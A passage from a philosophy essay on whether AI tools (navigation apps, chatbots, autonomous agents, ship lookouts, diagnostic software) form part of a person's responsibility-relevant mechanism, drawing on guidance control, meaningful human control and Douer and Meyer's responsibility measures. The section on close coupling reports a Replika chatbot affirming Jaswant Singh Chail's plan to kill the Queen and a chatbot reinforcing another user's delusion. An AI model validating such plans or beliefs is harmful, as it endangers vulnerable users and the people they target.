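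The strong version is convincing for privacy. If Otto keeps his notes online, an intruder can learn which street he will walk to when he wants to visit the museum. We would object to this whether or not the intruder had literally read Otto's mind. The strong version is less convincing for responsibility, at least on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because moving a mechanism's boundary can change whether it passes their test.

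Michelle Ciurria argued in 2015 that responsibility depends directly on factors outside the person, so we can take them into account without extending the person's mind to include them. Some familiar excuses fit this idea. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint isn't to blame, and nobody thinks the gun is part of her mind. We could likewise ask how the pharmacist's program, her training and the number of staff on duty affect what we can reasonably demand of her.

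If an approach like Ciurria's replaced guidance control altogether, the mechanism's boundary wouldn't matter, because everything relevant would count whether it was inside or outside. The strong version of the deflationary view would also make the boundary irrelevant if it were true of responsibility. Levy's weak principle makes it irrelevant only to questions about interference. Cassinadri's reply gives us a reason to stop asking whether the program is *cognitive* when we want to settle a moral question, but it leaves open whether the program belongs to the mechanism.

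Supporters of guidance control can accept much of what Ciurria says. They can test whether the pharmacist had control and then let outside factors increase or reduce her blame, since Fischer and Ravizza already distinguish being responsible from being blameworthy. But they can't run the test without a boundary for the mechanism, because they have to decide whether to hold her program fixed or let it vary.

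## Which AI systems could be part of a person's mechanism?

Moral reasons can't settle whether to hold the pharmacist's program fixed, so we have to return to how she and the program work together. A tool belongs to the mechanism she acts from if it is part of her own thinking and helped lead her to the act. She owns that mechanism only if she has decent evidence of how the tool goes wrong. Her program only displays warnings, but newer AI systems hold conversations, remember their users and carry out long tasks by themselves, so the answer may differ between systems.

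### Extending a person or working beside her

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) describes several possible relations between a person and a machine. They can form one extended agent, A[E], or be two separate agents, A+E. The machine can also replace the person, or the person can learn its method and stop needing it.

Their example is translation. Someone who feeds a whole novel into a program and uses the output has outsourced the job. If she studies the result and picks up some elegant ways of translating, she has learned from the program. In a third case, she knows a little of both languages and works through the text with the program, leaving it the easy sentences, correcting the ones that make no sense, and learning where it tends to fail. The program then extends her, and together they translate better than either could alone. The software might be the same in all three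 cases, so A[E] describes a way of working rather than a kind of product.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold call an extender's lack of autonomy "crucial". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and separates this from what the system can do. A system with many tools that often stops to ask for feedback is less autonomous than one that runs simple calculations unattended. So a very capable system could still be an extender.

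Hernández-Orallo and Vold also require that a person lose all of a tool's benefit, or more, when she no longer has the tool. This excludes anything she has learned from it, but it may exclude too much. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, imagine that Inga can remember the museum's address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. They think the notebook can still be part of her thinking on that occasion, just as paper can be part of a multiplication that someone could have done in her head. But Inga might lose nothing if someone took the notebook away, in which case the requirement would exclude it. Smart, Clowes and Clark's view works better for judging responsibility, because we want to know what produced the act, not how she would have managed without the tool.

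### Three systems compared

Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on and doesn't question its instructions as long as everything seems to be going well. We can compare the driver with a head teacher who spends an evening discussing with a conversational assistant whether to exclude a pupil who hit a classmate. The teacher describes what happened, asks for arguments on both sides and disputes some of the answers.

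The third user leads a research group and has a Secretary Agent, a term from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes her whatever needs her attention. It runs continuously and handles dozens of items an hour.

The table combines the trust-and-glue conditions with Heersmink's dimensions of integration where they overlap. Its last row adds the test of whether a tool's output could have led to the person's act.

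| | Driver's navigation app | Head teacher's assistant | Research leader's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| There when needed | Yes | Yes | Always running, but mostly without her |
| Automatic endorsement | Usually | Not if she is careful | Only of the arrangement |
| Past endorsement | No | Only of what she told it | Only of her instructions |
| Information flow | Two-way but narrow | Two-way and continuous | Mostly before and after the work |
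| Durability | Years | Potentially years | Open-ended |
| Use without attention | High | High | She isn't using it while it works |
| Ease of understanding | High | High for the words, lower for their accuracy | High for one email, low for the overall pattern |
| Fit to one user | Low | High | High |
| Change in the user's abilities | High | Uncertain | Slight |
| Output reaches her before she acts | Yes | Yes | Only for items it passes on |

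The driver has the app on for every trip, and the head teacher can open the assistant on her phone whenever she likes. The agent is always available too, but the research leader doesn't consult it before it sends most of her emails. All three arrangements can last. The driver has built up her skills with the app over a long period, and the agent's job has no end date. Osler (2025) points out in *Hallucinating with AI* that many chatbots can now draw on earlier conversations, so the head teacher's assistant can help her beyond a single evening.

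The condition of automatic endorsement is harder to meet. The driver mostly meets it, but the research leader can't endorse emails she hasn't seen, though she has accepted the arrangement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people shouldn't automatically endorse what a language model produces, so a model used well is "consulted, not extended". It therefore prefers the idea of an AI-extender, which doesn't require automatic endorsement. That seems right, because if automatic endorsement were required, the assistant could be part of the head teacher's thinking only if she used it badly.

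None of the three tools fully meets the condition of past endorsement, which Clark himself later dropped. The driver never endorsed today's detour around the roadworks. The assistant may repeat facts the head teacher supplied, but its arguments are new to her. The research leader approved some rules, but not the replies themselves.

Information flows most freely between the head teacher and her assistant, because each answer affects what she asks next. The driver gives a destination and her changing position, and gets directions back. The research leader gives instructions at the start, has little contact with the system while it works, and can inspect the results later.

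The driver follows an arrow without thinking about the app, and she knows what the arrow means. The head teacher types as easily as she would to a friend and understands every sentence, though a clear sentence about the rules on exclusion may still be wrong. The research leader doesn't think about her agent either, but that is because she isn't using it while it works. She could easily read any one of its emails, but she might not notice for months that the agent had been putting off every journalist.

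The app has much the same map for every driver. The assistant can adapt to what it has stored about the head teacher, and the agent works from the research leader's own contacts and confidentiality rules. The driver has become good at getting around the city with the app but could barely navigate without it. The head teacher may learn to consider objections she used to miss, or may stop looking for them herself. The agent changes how the research leader spends her day more than how she thinks.

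The last row matters most here. The instruction to turn left reaches the driver before she turns, and the assistant's arguments reach the head teacher before she decides. The agent sends an email declining an invitation without the research leader having thought about it, so the email didn't lead to anything she did. But if the agent passes on a complaint with a summary and she answers it herself, the summary may have helped shape her reply. The same agent can therefore contribute to her mechanism in one task and act outside it in the next.

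### What notebooks lack

Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote, and he doesn't need anyone else to maintain it. Most AI tools differ from it in at least some of these ways: they produce new content, their workings are hidden, a supplier can change them, they may serve someone else's aims, and their users may lose skills.

An AI system's production of new content doesn't count against its being part of a person's thinking, because people's own imaginations also produce things they never put there. New content doesn't count against ownership either, as long as the person knows what sort of thing the tool may invent. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, place work with generative AI between creation that a person steers from within and processes that extend outside her. If she barely steers the work, it is doubtful that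 the system is part of her thinking. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI is likely to substitute for students' own cognitive activity. If a student copies out an essay she hasn't thought about, the software has replaced her thinking.

An AI system can be part of a person's mechanism even if its workings are hidden. Hernández-Orallo and Vold note that people can use a pen or a keyboard smoothly without having it explained, and brains are even harder to inspect. But hidden workings count against the person's ownership of the mechanism when they also hide mistakes. A driver who takes a wrong turn may soon reach a dead end, whereas a made-up legal citation looks like a real one. Osler mentions a New York attorney who used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing cases that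 didn't exist. Such mistakes are now well known, so a lawyer today has much better evidence of what she is relying on than that attorney had.

Changes by a supplier mainly threaten ownership. Osler retells Robert Clowes's example of Cloud-Otto, who keeps a list of his favourite places in New York in an app. The supplier changes the free version to give him a general top ten instead, and he sets off without realising that the list is no longer his. Before the change, the app could have been as much a part of his memory as the notebook was. Afterwards, his years of experience are evidence only about the old service. Hernández-Orallo and Vold sensibly recommend that certification cover what happens when an extender changes or stops working.

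The supplier's obligations to Otto are a separate matter. Heinrichs and colleagues treat the end of a maker's support as a serious moral problem for implants but not for external tools. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that systematically disrupting someone's active reasoning environment needs a justification proportionate to what it cuts off, even if the system is only scaffolding. Like the weak version of Levy's principle, this requirement protects Otto whether or not the app is part of his mind.

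A tool may also serve someone else's aims. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes an agent's user from its owner, who keeps it running and can suspend it or shut it down. Suppose the navigation company takes money to route taxis past certain petrol stations. If the driver finds out, she will start checking the routes. That counts against the tool being part of her mechanism, because by Clark's test a channel she guards against deception is less like part of her mind. If she doesn't find out, she thinks she is taking the best route and has poor evidence about where her choices come from, which counts against her ownership of the mechanism.

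Loss of skill doesn't count against membership. Hernández-Orallo and Vold include a loss in their definition, and they speak of atrophy when a person without the tool loses more than it gave her. Suppose the driver could once find 60 of every 100 addresses unaided and now finds 98 with the app. If the app failed and she could still find 60, she would lose only its benefit. If she could find only 20, she would be worse off than before she had it. Her dependence doesn't by itself count against ownership, because she can knowingly accept it, but it does if she has also lost the ability to notice when a route makes no sense.

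### Close coupling and bad judgement

The integration dimensions measure how closely a person and a tool work together, and close coupling can make their joint thinking worse. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He believed he was a trained assassin from the Star Wars universe, and he had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, a companion chatbot made by Replika. The chatbot generated replies saying that his plan was wise, his training was good and he wasn't mad. After his arrest, a mental health assessment found that he had psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

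Osler argues that Chail's delusion was distributed across him and the chatbot. The chatbot was always on his phone and responded to him personally, and he relied on it to develop his plans over many conversations. On most of the dimensions of integration, the two were closely integrated.

We can test the joint process by holding Chail and the chatbot fixed and varying the facts. If Chail had had no training, the chatbot would still have praised his training, because it based its replies on what he told it. Osler expects similar problems in ordinary conversations, since a chatbot usually can't check what people say about their families or their day. A friend might have given Chail a reason to stop by asking questions or looking alarmed, but the chatbot did neither. If he had begun to doubt his sanity, its reassurance would have made the doubt easier to dismiss. In that respect, the two together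 were probably less responsive to reasons than Chail would have been alone.

We can't know what he would have done without it. Osler notes that people often don't act on their delusions, and speculates that the chatbot's approval may have helped him act on his. Chatbots can also have this sort of influence on people without psychosis. Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in an illusion after talking to ChatGPT about whether the world is a simulation.

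Osler thinks chatbots are so seductive because they work both as tools for thinking and as something like another person. This makes it harder to treat the chatbot Sarai as part of Chail's own thinking. Chail seems to have taken Sarai's approval as support from someone else, which he couldn't have got from rereading a diary. If Sarai was only part of his mind, he was agreeing with himself. It may be more accurate to say he treated it as a witness, which would make its replies part of his circumstances, however closely the two were coupled.

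### Tool or delegate?

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task and reports that it is becoming a prominent way for people to use AI agents. A human assistant who is delegated a task would be outside the person's mechanism, but *Self++* (2026) takes a different view of AI. It describes an arrangement in which the user and the AI revise a plan until the user endorses it, and the user can pause or correct the work at any time. The AI's agency is then "an operational extension of the user's chosen policy".

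But a human secretary may also follow her employer's policy exactly, and her thinking is still her own. Being under someone's authority is different from being part of that person. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judge separately how much work an AI should do and who should keep authority over important decisions. The research leader could keep all the authority and do none of the work. In the *Self++* arrangement, the AI might be part of the leader's thinking while the two of them revise the plan together, but not while it carries out the plan alone.

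Clark's recent work gives another reason to separate them. Smart and colleagues built Digital Andy, a language model with access to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, an app searches the database and gives the relevant passages to the model. They conclude that the database probably doesn't extend the model as the notebook extends Otto, because Otto looks things up himself, whereas the app does the searching for Digital Andy. According to a footnote, this is the lead author's view, and the others don't all agree on its importance. They add that newer, "agentic" models don't have this problem because they can decide for themselves when to search.

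If it matters who starts the process, the fact that the Secretary Agent starts its own searches counts against treating it as part of the research leader. When it passes a difficult message on to her, it uses her judgement as a resource, which *Extended Cognition and the Internet* calls human-extended machine cognition. Clark treats the person as the most active part of an extended process, but the research leader is hardly active during the hours when the agent works unattended.

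Still, a process isn't excluded from a person's mechanism just because it works alone. People sometimes go to bed with a problem and wake up with the answer, and nobody says that someone else solved it. An agent could similarly work overnight on whether the group should accept a grant, and leave a recommendation for the research leader to read before she decides. The parity principle gives some support for counting its work as hers. But her sleeping brain is part of the same system as the rest of her memories and concerns, while the agent has only what she and others have given it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold would treat the agent's work as outsourcing, like the translated novel. It is more natural to see the agent as an adviser whose report she can assess, and her decision as the result of her own deliberation about that report.

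So greater autonomy tends to turn a tool into a delegate, because more of its work never enters the person's thinking before she acts. But an AI delegate isn't much like a human one. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters, and correct her if she doesn't. The same conversation with an AI agent may not change how it behaves later. The agent also can't take responsibility for its work in Fischer and Ravizza's sense merely because someone has delegated to it, so even if A+E contains two agents, only the person can answer for what they do.

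The research leader could bring the agent's work back into her own deliberation by approving every email before it goes out. Baum and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of having the agent. It might not even work, because she could approve sixty drafts an hour without reading them, and their contents would never enter her thinking.

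## How do verdicts about control over AI change with the boundary?

Like the research leader with her unread drafts, people who supervise dangerous machines can have the last word but almost no influence on what happens. Whether we say they are in control depends partly on whether we count the machine as part of the mechanism. An invented case with numbers makes this easier to see.

### A lookout on the bridge

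A ship's officer, alone on the bridge at night, would have sufficient reason to turn in each of ten possible situations, such as a ferry crossing ahead or a fishing boat drifting without lights. Watching with her own eyes, she would notice four in time. The owners have installed an AI lookout that monitors the cameras and radar, and it flags eight: three of her four, and five of the six she would have missed. She turns at every flag and no longer looks for herself. One night the ship hits a yacht in the one situation that she would have noticed and the lookout missed.

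Suppose we draw the boundary around the officer alone and hold fixed her ordinary way of keeping watch. She responds in only four of ten situations, but one of those four involves the yacht. She could have recognised the reason that mattered, so she seems to have had control.

If the mechanism includes the lookout and we hold both fixed, the ship turns in eight situations. The pair is twice as responsive as the officer was, but it doesn't respond to the yacht. The officer would probably still have control under Fischer and Ravizza's definition, but she would not under Todd and Tognazzini's stricter version, which requires that she be able to recognise the reason actually present.

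We could also include the whole chain of people behind the lookout, such as the engineers who built it and the owners who bought it. Including them makes no difference on the night, because none of them is aboard, but it could make a large difference over a year. If officers report near misses and the engineers correct the software, the chain may come to respond to yachts.

Now suppose the lookout is faulty and flags only two situations, both of which the officer would have noticed anyway. She doesn't know about the fault and relies on the lookout just as much, and the ship hits the same yacht.

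| What we hold fixed | Turns with the good lookout | Turns with the faulty lookout | Does the ship turn for the yacht? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer keeping her own watch | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Yes |
| The officer and the lookout | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | No |
| The whole chain, that night | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | No |
| The whole chain, over a year | More than 8, if reports lead to repairs | More than 2, if someone tests the lookout | Only after a repair |

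Widening the boundary can therefore add responsiveness that the officer lacks or remove responsiveness that she has. The faulty lookout only removes it, but the good lookout does both. It detects an unlit fishing boat that the officer would never have seen, and it misses the yacht.

The first row of the table needs a qualification, because four out of ten is how the officer would do if she were looking, and she wasn't looking that night. Fischer and Ravizza test the process that actually ran, which in her case was waiting for a flag. If we hold that process fixed and vary the lookout, she turns whenever a flag appears, so she passes as the pharmacist does, who would have stopped at a warning. But she would pass with any lookout, even one that never flagged anything, so we learn very little from the test about her control over the ship.

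It seems better to judge her earlier decision to stop looking. If she had kept watch too, and turned whenever either she or the good lookout noticed something, the ship would have turned in nine out of ten situations. She could have recognised that as a reason to keep looking. If the owners had given her so much paperwork that she couldn't keep watch as well, relying on the good lookout would still have been better than relying on her own eyes.

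### How many reasons are enough?

Fischer and Ravizza don't set the fraction of circumstances in which a mechanism must respond to reasons, though eight out of ten sounds like enough and two out of ten doesn't. Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises their test as requiring that a mechanism recognise the relevant reasons in "many" circumstances and lead the agent to act on some reasons in "some". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a "sufficiently broad range" of circumstances and accept that in practice we may have to set a threshold for each purpose.

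A threshold would not be enough, because Fischer and Ravizza also want the reasons that a mechanism recognises to form an understandable pattern. A lookout that flags every large ship and no small boats has such a pattern, even if it flags only four of the ten situations. One that flags eight unrelated situations may not. A responsive lookout also has to stay silent when there is no reason to turn, which the ten situations do not test because the officer ought to turn in all of them. A lookout that raised a flag every minute of the night would score ten out of ten, even though following it would keep the ship from getting anywhere.

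### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include both requirements in their first condition for meaningful human control, which they call tracking. They use the wide boundary mainly to tell designers what a whole system should respond to.

They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, a tennis fan sees that Federer is about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, and comes back to watch him win. But rain had stopped play while she was in the kitchen, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Later the match resumes and he wins again. The fan's belief is true and she has good evidence for it, but she doesn't *know* that he won, because she would have believed the same if he had lost. Nozick requires that a belief change with the facts. For the lookout, this means two things:

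1. If there were a vessel in the way, the lookout would flag it.
2. If there were no vessel in the way, the lookout would not flag one.

A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A lookout that had learned to recognise ferries by the lights of the terminal behind them would likewise miss the same ferries on the open sea.

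The system must also track people's moral reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because there are children at the target, a weapon is under her control only if it detects the children and changes its behaviour accordingly. In full, the condition requires a system to respond demonstrably and verifiably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the result.

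A system can meet the condition by tracking the reasons of a designer, a legislator or someone else in the chain instead of the operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules that public authorities have set, not one driver's odd interpretation of them. The shipping company may want its ships to pass yachts at a distance of at least a mile, while an officer in a hurry would settle for half a mile. A lookout system that flags every yacht within a mile then meets the condition by ignoring the officer's preference. The system may be under meaningful human control even though the officer has very little control over it.

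Designers can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the good lookout would catch eight out of eight situations if the owners kept the ship out of waters where the two it misses can arise. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a "system" in this framework includes the people, institutions and infrastructure around the technology. Kozlovski also points out that reasons don't always favour a single course of action. If turning left would put a canoeist at risk, turning right would put a swimmer at risk, and neither risk is clearly worse, the balance of reasons gives no single answer for a system to track.

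In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) argues for the widest boundary. Umbrello recounts Merel Ekelhof's example of a pilot who bombs a military compound at night in heavy rain. Experts have already checked the target and estimated the risk to civilians. The pilot flies within range, the onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot authorises the release, and the bombs steer themselves by GPS. The pilot never sees the compound. Umbrello concludes that the pilot's own control isn't meaningful enough, and that we should ask about control by the military as an organisation, together with the weapon's designers.

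This describes well where the decisions are made, but widening the boundary doesn't make the system respond to every reason the pilot misses. If the planners had discovered a school next to the compound, they could have cancelled the mission, so the organisation responds to that reason even though the pilot could not have seen the school. But if a family had taken shelter in the compound after the briefing, neither the pilot nor the planners would have known.

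### Reasons and intentions

Later writers on tracking often treat the reasons a system should track as intentions or plans. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, for example, arrange them on a scale. A car might steer right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, because she plans to go home, or because she wants to be rested for work the next day.

Veluwenkamp argues this is a mistake, because people's intentions can fail to match the reasons they have. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A *motivating* reason is a state of mind that leads someone to do it, such as a belief and a desire together. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly thinks it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. The officer intends to hold her course because she believes the sea ahead is clear. A lookout that tracked this intention would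 help her sail into the yacht, but one that tracked her normative reasons would warn her.

Veluwenkamp's main argument starts from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. In their idealised example, an addict with an irresistible urge acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one, but she cannot act on her normative reasons to stop. If the theory were about motivating reasons, it would count her as responsive to reasons, the opposite of what Fischer and Ravizza intend. An account of human control that relies on their theory for its plausibility therefore has to be about normative reasons too.

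The argument is convincing, but it raises a problem for one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples. A commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They say that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. On Veluwenkamp's interpretation it apparently doesn't, since it can't respond to the strong normative reasons against the attack. Yet she is still plainly responsible. We can explain this by pointing out that she decided to launch and could have decided otherwise for a good reason, but then the weapon's responsiveness isn't what makes her responsible.

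### Tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, tracing, is their counterpart to ownership. It requires that a system's behaviour trace back to at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it who meets two requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of those effects and her role.

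Philosophers already used the idea of tracing to explain why, for example, a drunk driver is responsible for hitting someone even if he was too drunk to control the car. They trace his responsibility to his own earlier choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to trace responsibility from one person to another.

They discuss a pilot whose aircraft has a system for avoiding collisions. The pilot ought to check in advance whether the aircraft will let him do what he may have to do. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system later prevents him from avoiding another aircraft, he may be responsible for the collision. But he can't inspect everything and has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and one of them did not, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers ought to build systems that users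 can check without undue difficulty.

A weapon is under meaningful human control only if at least one person both knows its limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody does both, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though no one intends to misuse it.

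The same could happen on the ship. An engineer knows that the lookout misses some yachts but thinks answering for collisions is the officer's job. The officer accepts that job but thinks the lookout misses nothing, and nobody has given her a way to find out otherwise. A clear warning in the manual could enable her to meet both requirements without changing how often the lookout flags anything. How much she would have to understand is less clear, because the framework, as Kozlovski notes, deliberately leaves open whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough or whether someone needs expert knowledge of how it works inside.

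### Does tracing bring back an owner?

Tracing connects a person to the outcome, but not in the way that ownership does. For Fischer and Ravizza, ownership is a relation between someone and the mechanism *she acts from*. Suppose the engineer told the managers about the missed yachts, failed to persuade them to delay the sale, and accepts that people may resent him for staying in the job. He meets both requirements, but he didn't decide to sell, and the officer's failure to turn didn't come from the engineer's own mechanism.

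Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do require more of the people to whom we trace an outcome, who must be able and motivated to take active steps to prevent harm. That makes the condition more plausible, but we then have to ask what the engineer, the manager and the officer could each have done from their own positions. We are back to several people, each with their own mechanism, as we were with the two pilots. The condition also doesn't tell us how to divide the blame if all three meet it.

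Veluwenkamp finds a related problem with tracking. Proponents of the framework suggest that we can identify who is responsible for a system by asking whose reasons it tracks. This doesn't work if reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that they don't depend on who has them. If someone should visit her mother because it is *her* mother, her reason is agent-relative. But if she should go because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, anyone able to produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral. The officer, the engineer and the owner would then share the reason not to hit the yacht, and knowing that the lookout tracks it wouldn't tell us which of them is responsible.

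Veluwenkamp describes three ways supporters of the framework could respond. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to rejecting many moral theories. They could say that systems should track motivating reasons, which always belong to someone in particular, but then they could no longer rely on theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they could use only tracing, not tracking, to assign responsibility, which Veluwenkamp prefers.

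That option seems right, and the case for it doesn't depend on utilitarianism, since on almost any moral theory everyone in the chain has some reason to prevent a collision. But if tracing alone determines who is responsible, the wide boundary has lost much of its connection with guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza test a mechanism for responsiveness to find out whether a particular person had control, whereas tracking applies that test to a system to find out whether it is good enough to use.

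### Four properties to design for

Engineers can't build "tracking" or "tracing" directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore translate the two conditions into four properties of systems in which people and AI work together. They illustrate the properties with automated cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews, but we can apply them to the ship as well:

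1. **A moral operating domain.** Designers state explicitly where the system can work and where it ought to work, and keep it within those limits. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but it ought not to. The owners might rule out using the lookout near a sailing school, even if it works there most of the time.
2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI have suitable pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. If a driver thinks that the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is driving. The officer should know that the lookout misses some yachts, and the lookout should have some way to register that she has stopped watching.
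3. **Ability and authority.** A person's responsibility should not exceed her authority to control the system, and her authority should not exceed her ability. The officer is free to turn at any moment, but this is of little use if she has no idea what is ahead.
4. **Explicit links.** In the forward direction, anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system knows at the time that she is responsible for it. In the backward direction, investigators can readily identify the human decisions that led to an outcome. The manager who removed the human lookout from the night watch should know that he may have to answer for it, and the records should show that he did it.

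Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the properties by combining ideas from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design, and present the list as a guide for practice. The list is useful partly because it uses more than one boundary. The operating domain concerns the whole system, while the rule about ability concerns what one person can do.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that people who supervise automation lose awareness of the situation, and sometimes their skills as well. The officer could have noticed the yacht while she was keeping watch, but lost that ability when she stopped looking. If the third property limits her responsibility to what she was able to do at the moment of the collision, she becomes less responsible by paying less attention. To avoid that result, we again have to trace her responsibility back to the decision to stop looking. Tracing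 responsibility back also gives us a reason to blame the owners if they designed a watch on which nobody could stay alert.

### Physicians with diagnostic software

Doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis can be in a position much like the officer's. *The augmented physician* describes AI as an extension of human cognition that supports doctors without replacing them. The tasks it mentions include filtering the medical literature, flagging safety signals and summarising a patient's data. A defender of embedded cognition could accept all of this, because "extension" here seems to mean only that the software helps doctors handle more information than they could alone.

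Software that is part of a doctor's work in this way can still take over some of her judgement. *Diffused responsibility* points out that where software outperforms experts, as some systems do at detecting skin cancer, a doctor may come to trust herself less and rely on the software more. Suppose she stops examining moles that the software calls harmless, and it misses a cancer that she would have spotted. The doctor and the software together may catch more cancers than she did alone, but, as with the yacht, they don't respond to this one.

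People who expect to use such software often think it won't change the doctor's role. In the interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 7 of 11 healthcare professionals and 17 of 20 patients said the cardiologist's role would stay the same, either because the tool would be one source of information among many or because doctors and patients should decide together. But 5 of the professionals thought others, such as general practitioners using the tool, might partly replace cardiologists. These were expectations about a possible future tool, and the officer may also have expected to keep looking when the owners first installed the lookout.

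Some philosophers have asked whether the extended mind could solve the problem of responsibility in medicine. In the volume edited by Heinrichs and colleagues, Marco Stier describes a dilemma in which doctors may deny patients the best care by refusing to use AI, but may make it impossible to assign responsibility properly when something goes wrong if they use it. Stier tries treating the doctor and the software as one coupled cognitive system, but concludes that a responsibility gap remains and is pessimistic about closing it.

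That conclusion fits the officer's case. Counting the software as part of the doctor's thinking doesn't give her a new way to notice its mistakes or the evidence she needs to own the mechanism.

Heinrichs (2020) raises a more general problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Extended Minds*. The chapter argues that theories of the extended mind lead to counterintuitive results when combined with our usual practice of explaining and judging behaviour one individual at a time. Its subtitle mentions a "diffusion of responsibility" within a single person. This would be odd because we normally divide blame between separate parties, such as a doctor and a software company, whereas if the software is part of the doctor's mind, we seem to be dividing the blame between two parts of her.

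### Measuring the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, who study how people work with automation, have proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes to a decision that she makes with a machine's help. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use the concept of entropy from information theory, written H, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a toss of a coin with two heads has none. If X is what the person does and Y is what the machine displays, then:

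*human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)*

H(X) is our uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine displayed. Her share is 1 if her choices are independent of the display and 0 if the display completely determines them. The officer turns exactly when the lookout raises a flag, so her share is 0 whether the lookout flags eight situations or two.

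Suppose she had kept looking and turned whenever either she or the good lookout noticed something. The ship then turns in nine of the ten situations, which gives an H(X) of about 0.47 bits if all ten are equally likely. The lookout flags eight situations, and she always turns after a flag, so no uncertainty remains in those. She turns in one of the other two, which leaves one bit of uncertainty a fifth of the time, or 0.2 bits on average. Her share is 0.2 divided by 0.47, or about 43%. With the faulty lookout, her share rises to about 67% although the ship turns in only four situations, so a larger human share can go with a worse result.

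Douer and Meyer tested their model on 60 students, who played the part of quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle and had to accept or reject it. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. For half the students the overlap was large, so they could not judge well by eye, and for the other half it was smaller. A red or green signal showed how a computer had classified the item. Each student worked with two systems, one that was right about 69% of the time and one that was right about 87% of the time. The researchers compared the students' actual share with the share that the model predicted for someone who made the best use of all the information:

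| How well students could judge by eye | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Poorly | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Well | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Well | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when students with poor information had the more accurate system. These students should have relied mostly on the system, but they contributed almost four times as much as the model predicted. On average, they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the signal. The officer made the opposite mistake by relying on her lookout even where her own eyes were better.

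Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, which is the person's contribution to the outcome, not whether she deserves blame. Someone can contribute a great deal by interfering where she shouldn't. We also can't use their formula to decide where the mechanism ends, because we have to separate the person from the machine before applying it, and that already assumes a narrow boundary. Anyone who counts the lookout as part of the officer's mechanism will object to treating its flags as Y and her turns as X.

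The measure is also an average over many decisions. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) explain that it can't be calculated for a single past event, such as one collision, and offer two other measures for that purpose. The first compares the person's final estimate of the situation with the estimates she would have made from her own information alone and from the machine's alone. The officer had gathered no information of her own, so her share would again be 0. The second compares the expected benefit of what she did with that of her best option, given what she knew at the time. Since the lookout was silent and she had no other information, holding her course could get a perfect score. Neither measure tells us whether she should have been looking, which is what we most want to know.

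### Whom people blame

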